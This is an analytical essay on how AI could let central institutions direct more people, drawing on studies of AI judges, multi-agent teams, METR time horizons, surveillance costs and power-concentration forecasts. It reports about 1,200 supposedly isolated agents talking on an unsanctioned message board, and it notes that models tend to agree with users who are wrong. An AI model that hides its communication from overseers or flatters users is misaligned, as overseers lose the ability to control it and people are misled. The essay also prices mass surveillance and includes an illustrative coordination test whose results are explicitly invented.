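AI is already good at following legal rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The judges were somewhat influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but the model simply followed precedent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in another experiment, about which country's or state's law should apply, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models made none. Posner, who ran these experiments with colleagues, also sees the rigidity as a weakness.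 Law students apply rules mechanically too, and he doubts anyone would want them as judges.

It is less clear what AI should do when the rules don't cover a case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models marked answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, but 22 of the models came close to the majority's. An agency that used such models would settle an open question the same way for everyone, perhaps without noticing that it was open.

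An official also can't rely on a good explanation as a sign of a good decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares models' predictions with rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 scored answers, the reasoning was about as thorough when the prediction was wrong as when it was right.

Some decisions are not mainly about applying a rule. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) finds that models do not reproduce how child welfare workers reach a decision, which can involve repeated discussion with colleagues and supervisors.

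### Checking subordinates' reports

Double-entry bookkeeping let an owner in Florence check a branch's arithmetic, but only a visit could show whether a debtor existed. AI can check a report against many other records at unpredictable times. In Calvo and Wellisz's theory, that kind of supervision removes the limit that loss of control sets on how many levels a hierarchy can have.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system for checking decisions about food aid in California. The system translates the eligibility rules into formal logic, then tests whether the agency's stated reason for a decision follows from the rules and the facts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses simulation to explore how AI could cut payment errors in SNAP, the national program that provides this aid.

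AI can also compare officials with each other. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) builds models of individual judges' decisions, tests them on other judges' cases, and identifies the conditions under which two judges decide differently. A ministry could do this for all its caseworkers. But an official who differs from the others may be the only one who understood an unusual case, and a ministry that treats every difference as an error will lose that official's judgement.

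Someone also has to act on what the check finds. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose software flagged fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for following up, so its response was slow and inconsistent.

### Directing many AI agents

McCallum's organization chart and telegraph let a few managers direct thousands of railroad workers. Software that coordinates AI agents does a similar job, but a company can add a thousand agents without hiring or training anyone. Whether the extra agents help depends heavily on the task.

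*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks.

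Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately with nobody checking their work, but only 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked each contribution. Kim and colleagues condensed these patterns into a formula that explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

A coordinator can become a bottleneck, for the same reason a human manager does. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system without a coordinator. Agents choose their own subtasks, announce them to the others, test their work and merge it into a shared copy. The researchers gave the agents six hours to recreate large programs from scratch without internet access.

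| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, Pandoc (a document converter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.1% |

The first 127 extra agents added 17 percentage points on Pandoc, and the next 896 added about four. Each agent also brought more computing power, so the experiment does not show whether a single agent with more time would have caught up. Still, a thousand agents were able to work on one project without getting hopelessly in each other's way. In larger groups, some agents specialized in combining other agents' work, although nobody had assigned them that role.

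Other studies found much less benefit:

- In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 cut efficiency from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini.
- In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), quality held steady from 64 self-organizing agents to 256, but about 45% of the 256 chose to do nothing.
- *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams this number reaches a ceiling, and further agents mostly repeat what the others have found.

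Most of these results fit the explanation in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) that teams do well when work divides into separate parts and badly when the parts depend closely on each other. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) adds that structured coordination can limit communication overhead as a team grows. Several tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the exact figures will become outdated sooner than the general pattern.

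The pattern matters for institutions because much administrative work divides easily. Processing a million benefit claims is mostly a set of separate tasks that agents can handle with little communication, while designing a new benefit is harder to divide.

A centre that lets agents organize themselves may not know what they are doing. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

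### Ranking the six

An institution can handle only as many cases as its slowest step allows. Suppose an agency can read ten million files a year, decide 500,000 cases and follow up 50,000 of them with calls and letters. Software that reads a hundred times as many files will not help it follow up a single extra case. A capability therefore raises institutional scale most if it relieves the step where organizations usually get stuck. By that standard the order is:

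1. Directing many AI agents. Follow-up was a bottleneck in several of the cases, and agents could write to people, check their answers and prepare the next decision. They could also replace officials who might have refused an order. They cannot yet do the physical part of the work, such as searching a house.
2. Applying rules to each case. Robodebt sent about as many notices in a week as officers had previously reviewed in a year, roughly a fiftyfold increase, using only simple arithmetic. AI that can read evidence could extend this to decisions that no formula could handle.
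3. Reading every record. The capabilities above depend on it, but without them it mostly produces longer lists of people to investigate.
4. Checking subordinates' reports. This lets each manager direct more people. In the earlier example, a wider span of control let a firm grow about fourfold with the same managers, a large gain but far less than fiftyfold.
5. Condensing reports. A leader gets a better overview of the organization but has no more hours in which to use it.
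6. Codifying tacit knowledge. It has to happen separately in each trade, workers can resist it, and the results go out of date.

The top two capabilities rank close together. If the ranking were based only on what has already happened, applying rules would come first, because large teams of agents still get their best results mainly in software. The ranking also fits a government office better than a company. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters gains nothing by owning a café that only its manager knows how to run, so codifying that knowledge should rank near the top for a chain that depends on such managers.

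The ranking assumes that the agents do what the people in charge want. If they do not, the institution may handle far more cases while those people direct fewer of them.

### The Chancellor Trap

People at the top can lose control even if every system works as designed. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that power tends to pass to whoever prepares a ruler's information, and illustrates this with three episodes from imperial China.

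Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that nobody dared contradict him in front of the emperor. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor began to decide which ones he saw first. Niu points out that a report of famine could not affect the emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if it arrived afterward. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to rule alone, but there were too many documents for one man to handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each, which the emperor could reject but usually approved.

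Niu sees a modern equivalent of each. Developers train language models partly on human approval, and the models often agree with a user who is wrong. Search systems pass only the few documents they rank highest to the model or the reader, and the rest go unseen. A fluent draft is also easier to sign than to check, and a minister who receives 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

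The comparison is imperfect because Zhao Gao wanted power, whereas a search system may have no aims at all. If an aide or a supplier chooses how the system ranks documents, control may pass to that person or company, where it is as concentrated as before but harder to see. If nobody chose the ranking deliberately, the minister has lost control without anyone else gaining it.

Niu also tested the related claim that capable digital administrations keep AI failures out of public view. In ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, when a government put more of its services online, the public record was less likely to contain any AI incident in that country the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood.

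This is weak evidence. The result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and a second version that meets the standard relies on only six countries. The database also includes failures by private companies, which have little to do with government websites. Niu accepts that the figures cannot show whether a government has fewer failures or hides them.

The historical argument is more persuasive, but software is only part of the reason leaders fail to hear things. Niu writes that Robodebt's automation kept the Cabinet from seeing the harm Robodebt was doing. Officials also hid information from the Ombudsman, and the minister sidestepped a whistleblower's complaint. Leaders sometimes prefer not to know, and a system that condenses the reports they receive makes it easier for them to avoid finding out.

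Niu's remedy is to deliberately add some friction, such as a record of which documents a system retrieved and a required pause before approval. This would slow the institution down and use up some of the capacity AI added.

### The same tools in other hands

Citizens, courts and competitors can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a free society towards either a state that watches and controls everyone or one too weak to govern because private groups have gained so much power. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on who can use each capability.

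| Capability | Use outside the centre | What the centre has that others lack | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every record | A journalist searches published contracts | Tax, health and police files | Strongly the centre |
| Checking reports | An auditor tests every decision | Internal records | The centre, unless auditors have access |
| Condensing reports | A legislator gets to the point of a 200-page rule | Unpublished reports | Slightly the centre |
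| Directing agents | A rival firm hires the same agents | Money for computing, legal powers | Whoever can pay |
| Applying rules | A claimant checks what the law entitles them to | The power to make the decision | Roughly even |
| Codifying knowledge | A restaurant owner uses methods that only chains had | Recordings of thousands of employees | Often outsiders |

People outside an institution can already use some of these tools. *Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (2025) presents a system that reads companies' privacy policies, which few people would read themselves, and compares them with what a particular user will accept. The system can warn users about a company's terms but can't make the company change them.

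AI could help most by making decisions cheaper to contest. For the woman with a false Robodebt bill and little chance of winning, contesting the bill cost slightly more than it was likely to save her. If an AI assistant cut her costs from $700 to $50, contesting the bill would be worthwhile.

A tribunal would then have many more cases. If a quarter of the people who received Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices had appealed, the tribunal would have faced 5,000 appeals a week. It could use AI to keep up, but a model that shares the agency's blind spots may confirm the agency's mistakes. The models that marked the Thai exam show how easily this could happen. Careless use of AI also creates work for judges, who have to check what lawyers submit. According to Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, more than 1,700 legal cases have involved facts, precedents or laws that AI made up.

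Competitors are better placed than claimants to keep an institution in check, since they can buy the same models and already have their own records. Competition should therefore restrain a company like Block more than it restrains a welfare office, which has no rivals.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, within countries as well as between them, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. Such access would help most where outsiders mainly lack skill, as the restaurant owner does. It would help a postmaster accused of theft much less, because the postmaster would also need the logs showing how Horizon reached its figure.

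## How to measure and forecast these capabilities

Auditors, courts and competitors can keep up with a growing institution only if they notice its growth in time. No widely used AI test measures how many units one centre can direct. The best-known test instead measures the length of tasks a single AI agent can finish.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator METR arrives at this figure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The curve has roughly the form

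*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*),

where *t* is the human time, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

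A manager cannot safely leave an agent with a 27-hour horizon to do 27 hours of work unchecked. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. METR (2026), in a post by one of the method's main authors, points out that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better, and that measuring horizons at 99% would require far more tasks.

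The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated horizon of ten hours might really be four or 23. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

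We can't infer much about institutional scale from METR's time horizons. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. Much of a large institution's work consists of separate tasks like these. Robodebt's income averaging would have taken a clerk a few minutes per person, and it affected hundreds of thousands of people, so an AI with a ten-minute horizon could do great harm in such an office. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and when the January post appeared, none of them involved working with a person over several exchanges. An AI with a 27-hour horizon might therefore still be unable to coordinate 100 cafés.

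In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon of a little over two hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agency using a similar model on a million cases would get some kinds of case wrong again and again, as Robodebt did with casual workers, rather than spread its errors evenly.

METR has also started to test judgement, which a headquarters needs more than coding ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly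 below the bar" a year ago.

AI can perform much worse at work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the projections convert scores on other benchmarks into METR's units, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tests of central coordination would probably also overstate how well AI performs at work.

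### What the laboratories and the EU look for

AI companies publish frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they test for. The EU has a code of practice that makers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with its AI law. The table lists the categories in the 2025 versions.

| Document | Categories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Biological and Chemical", "Cybersecurity", "AI Self-improvement" |
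| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; "harmful manipulation"; machine-learning research; reasoning that could undermine human control |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon; "loss of control"; "cyber offence"; "harmful manipulation" |

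None of these lists includes surveillance or power concentration. The EU code comes closest. An appendix mentions privacy and "concentration of power" among further risks a company should consider, but the company has to assess only the four listed risks in every case.

OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission. Its framework tracks a capability only if the risk can be measured and the harm would be severe, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Institutional scale fails the first condition because it has no accepted measure. A system that helped a government detain a million people without killing thousands of them might fail the second.

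A laboratory could reasonably reply that surveillance is a matter for rules about use, because a model that summarizes case notes for a pension office can do the same for the secret police, and its test score would be the same in both cases. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, which the Defense Department refused to accept, was such a rule. A test could still measure how much a customer could do by breaking the rule.

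### A test of coordination

The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented. It is meant to measure processing capacity, the *K* in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Nobody has measured *K* for a real company.

1. Researchers build simulated organizations of 10, 100 and 1,000 workshops. Each workshop makes one part and needs parts from five others, so a decision about one affects its neighbours.
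2. Every simulated week, each workshop sends the centre a written report. One in ten lies, for example by hiding spare capacity to get an easier target. A few also know something useful that no form asks about, like the captain of Hayek's half-empty steamer.
3. The centre reads the reports, asks questions, inspects up to 2% of the workshops and sends each one an order.
4. After 20 simulated weeks, the researchers add up what the whole organization has produced.

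Total output is a poor score, because workshops would produce something without any centre. A better one is the share of the possible coordination gain,

*S* = (*V* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*),

where *V* is what the organization produced, *A* is what the workshops would produce if each decided alone, and *B* is the most that anyone could get from them with all the facts. In a real company nobody knows *B*, but researchers who wrote the simulation can calculate it or come close.

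A head manager and four managers under them run each organization twice, first without AI and then with it. The percentages are their share of the possible gain.

| Workshops | No centre (*A*) | Best possible (*B*) | Five managers | Same managers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,450 (90%) | 1,475 (95%) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 13,500 (70%) | 14,250 (85%) |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 110,000 (20%) | 130,000 (60%) |

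With 1,000 workshops, the managers using AI get 87% of the best possible output. The workshops would have reached 67% with no centre, so the managers add 20 percentage points.

The main result is the size of the largest organization in which the centre keeps 80% of the gain. If the share falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, the limit is about 30 workshops for managers without AI and about 160 for managers with it. The number of managers is the same in both cases, so this fivefold increase measures a scale-enabling capability. A third set of runs, with AI and no managers, would show how far the same system could replace labour.

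Researchers should publish the whole table as well as the headline result, because going from 100 workshops to 1,000 may be much harder than going from 10 to 100, as Fithian found for longer tasks. They should also vary how much the workshops depend on each other. Teams of AI agents do well when work divides into separate parts, so a test with weak links between workshops would overstate their ability.

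Human comparisons cost money, which is one reason METR has so few long tasks. If each run takes five managers two days at $50 an hour, it costs $4,000. Ten runs with AI and ten without, at each of three sizes, would cost $240,000. The simulated workshops should be much cheaper. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond Douglas notes that researchers can already simulate hundreds of interacting agents, and he would like someone to build tools that make such experiments easy.

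Resistance is the hardest part to simulate. A factory director whose bonus depends on a lie will plan it more carefully than a program instructed to lie, and will learn from being caught. If one model plays both the centre and the workshops, it may recognize its own style of lying. Simulated workshops also follow orders, whereas Soviet ministries blocked a whole computer network. Some simulated workshops should therefore delay, misread or ignore their orders, because otherwise the test would overstate how much a real centre could control.

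### The price of reading everything

Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate some institutional abilities, without a coordination test. Suppose a government wants to read everything that ten million people write. At 5,000 words per person per day, a generous figure for most people, that is 50 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 417,000 full-time readers, and more to cover weekends.

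East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was one of the largest in history relative to population. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. At the same ratio, a population of ten million would have about 55,000 full-time staff. Reading everyone's words would have taken more than seven times as many people, and those readers would have had no time to follow, question or arrest anyone.

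Fifty billion words are about 67 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Companies charge by the token, and prices differ widely between models. The table uses two list prices from late 2025: 10 cents per million tokens for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and $5 per million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models.

| Method | Cost per day | Cost per year |
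|---|---|---|
| 417,000 readers at $20,000 a year | $23 million | $8.3 billion |
| Capable model reads everything | $333,000 | $122 million |
| Small model reads everything | $6,700 | $2.4 million |
| Small model reads everything, capable model rereads 1% | $10,000 | $3.7 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because it costs little more than using the small model alone and the better model makes the final selection. Having the small model write a short note on each person would add a few hundred dollars a day. A government with its own computers and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay for chips and electricity instead.

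METR's method deliberately excludes work that splits easily into smaller tasks, because such work isn't really long. One of METR's examples is searching ten million words of text for a few specific items.

Besides reading messages, the government has to obtain them, which encryption can prevent, and act on what it finds. If the system flags one in a thousand of 10 million people each day, officers have 10,000 people to investigate. If each officer can handle four a day, that takes 2,500 officers. This is still a large force, but its ratio of officers to population is less than a twentieth of the Stasi's, and it could reach people whose letters the Stasi had no time to read. The cost of reading, which used to protect most people's letters, is now hardly an obstacle, and the estimate is most useful for showing which obstacles remain.

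### Signs to watch in real institutions

Tests measure what AI could do for a central institution, but someone has to monitor companies and governments to see whether such institutions are actually growing. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that societies need better ways to forecast and make sense of events before ordinary people lose their influence, because afterwards they may be unable to act on what they learn.

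| Indicator | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of management | Organization charts, staff records, online career profiles | A layer can stay in place while headquarters watches it more closely |
| Span of control | The same, plus surveys of managers | A firm can rename its managers, and a wide span can mean neglect as easily as control |
| Officials per person governed | Government payroll statistics | It leaves out contractors and unpaid informants |
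| Linked databases | Privacy notices, data-matching agreements, tenders | Software can search databases together without merging them |
| Success rate of appeals | Tribunal statistics | It leaves out everyone who never appealed |

The number of officials is an especially misleading measure because technologies of control have often increased it. The number could fall because AI has replaced officials, or rise because alerts have given them more people to visit. Decisions per official are more informative. When Robodebt went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week, staff figures would have shown little of the change, but notices per official would have shown it at once.

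The success rate of appeals doesn't measure the share of wrong decisions that get corrected. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 5,000 of them wrong, and its tribunal can hear 1,000 appeals a year. Software then lets the agency make two million decisions a year with the same error rate, so 100,000 are wrong. If the tribunal hears 1,000 appeals in each year and 800 succeed, the success rate is 80% both times, but the share of wrong decisions corrected falls from 16% to 0.8%. To estimate that share, an auditor has to check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

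Douglas describes what it would take to combine such figures into an index of disempowerment. Someone would have to choose the features of the world that matter, find ways to measure and forecast them, build a balanced set, and allow for important things that nobody can measure. Douglas does not offer a finished index and welcomes even small contributions.

The indicators should be multiplied, not averaged. Analysts could score each government from 0 to 1 on how many people it can reach and on how hard its decisions are to contest. A government with 0.9 for reach and 0.1 for difficulty averages 0.5, the same as one with 0.5 for each, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25. A government with 0.9 for both gets 0.81. The product is still crude, but it fits the cases better because wide reach did the most damage where people could not contest decisions. For example, a national pension office with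 a good appeals system should score lower than the Xinjiang platform.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

The earlier technologies offer a first guess at how long AI might take to have a large effect. Among those that had one, the delay from first practical use ranged from about a year for Robodebt to about 80 years for double-entry bookkeeping, with the middle of the range at 30 to 45 years. It would be unwise to apply that middle figure to AI, because there are only a few cases, the starting dates are partly a matter of choice, and the range leaves out planning by computer, which never had a large effect. The reasons for the delays, mostly missing records, standards and legal powers, are more useful than their average length.

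A forecaster should estimate separately when AI will be able to do a task and how long a particular institution will take to start using it. A tax office with digital files and clear legal authority might need a year or two, while a health service that still has paper records and must follow a strict privacy law might need 20 years.

Forecasts of AI's abilities can change quickly. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. METR's range for the speed-up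 was 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom would have justified a much smaller change in the forecasts. In January, a METR post had noted that changing one poorly known parameter in the forecasting group's model could move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

Forecasts about institutions are worth more if somebody can later check them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a scenario in which AI lets a small group "severely disempower a majority of people" in a way that becomes entrenched. This is a sensible account of the danger, but two honest people could disagree for years about whether it had happened. Narrower questions avoid that:

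- Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set a capability threshold for surveillance or power concentration by the end of 2027?
- Will a listed company with more than 10,000 employees report an average of 30 or more subordinates per manager by the end of 2028?
- Will a national government let AI make final decisions on more than a million benefit claims in one year by the end of 2028, with no official reviewing each one?
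- Will managers using AI keep 80% of the coordination gain with 1,000 units, in a published test, by the end of 2029?

If a forecaster gives such events a 20% chance, about one in five should happen. After 50 questions, it is fairly clear whose forecasts deserve attention on questions that nobody can check in time.

### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the estimate in its newsletter in November 2026.

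The figure assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. The overall chance also depends on how likely those conditions are. For illustration, if superintelligence had a 70% chance of arriving, and developers then had a 50% chance of solving alignment, this scenario would add about eight percentage points to the overall chance. A reader who ignored the conditions could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

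More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see that a company is becoming too powerful and can stop it.

The order that made federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products gives that reasoning some support. But the reasoning also depends on a government noticing in time, and there is no standard measure of how many people or firms a company's AI can direct. A government that depends on that company's models for its own intelligence reports may notice even less.

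The ranges around the 23% are wide, and nonplus openly says that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. If the two agree, that shows nonplus is consistent, but it isn't independent evidence for the forecast. Errors also multiply when a route requires several events. If it requires five and the probability estimate for each is a fifth too high, the combined estimate will be about two and a half times the correct value.

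No small group has ever controlled the whole world, so there is no past event to check a forecast against. Other estimates don't help much either. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen with nobody in control.

The estimate also concerns only how many people end up controlling the future. That number would not change if a ministry extended its reach from one million people to 100 million, with thousands of officials sharing its power. The 23% is most useful for showing which routes one careful person finds most likely. It gives good reason to watch governments at least as closely as AI companies, but does little to support 23% over 10% or 40%.

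### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can stop working once people have a reason to improve their score, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A company that wants to look flat can rename its managers, as Block could with its player-coaches. An agency that wants fewer successful appeals can settle the strongest cases privately before a tribunal hears them. Another difficulty, which Douglas raises, is that governments may themselves have reasons to reduce people's influence and so may not want an accurate measure.

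This problem is worse for AI tests. METR's January post points out that developers can train a model on anything a computer can mark automatically, which includes the coordination test. If the test were released in full, developers could use it to train models to run large organizations from the centre, including dealing with lies told within them. Many would do so for harmless reasons, such as improving supply chains, but a ministry that wanted to control more people could use the same models and pick the best one from the published results.

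A ministry or a large company can find out what AI does for it without any public test, by trying the software in ten offices, then 100, then 1,000. Keeping test results secret would therefore mostly hide them from outsiders such as courts, journalists and legislators, who cannot run such trials. The better compromise is to publish how large an organization each system can coordinate but keep the scenarios private, as METR does with many of its tasks. A determined developer could still build a similar test, but would have to write the scenarios itself.

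Researchers could also test how many decisions reviewers can check. They could give a tribunal with a fixed staff a set of decisions with hidden errors, and record how many it can review while still catching 80% of the errors. If AI lets an agency decide 20 times as many cases but lets the tribunal review only five times as many, people are less able to challenge the agency's decisions, however accurate those decisions are. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, so for now there may be nobody to run either test.
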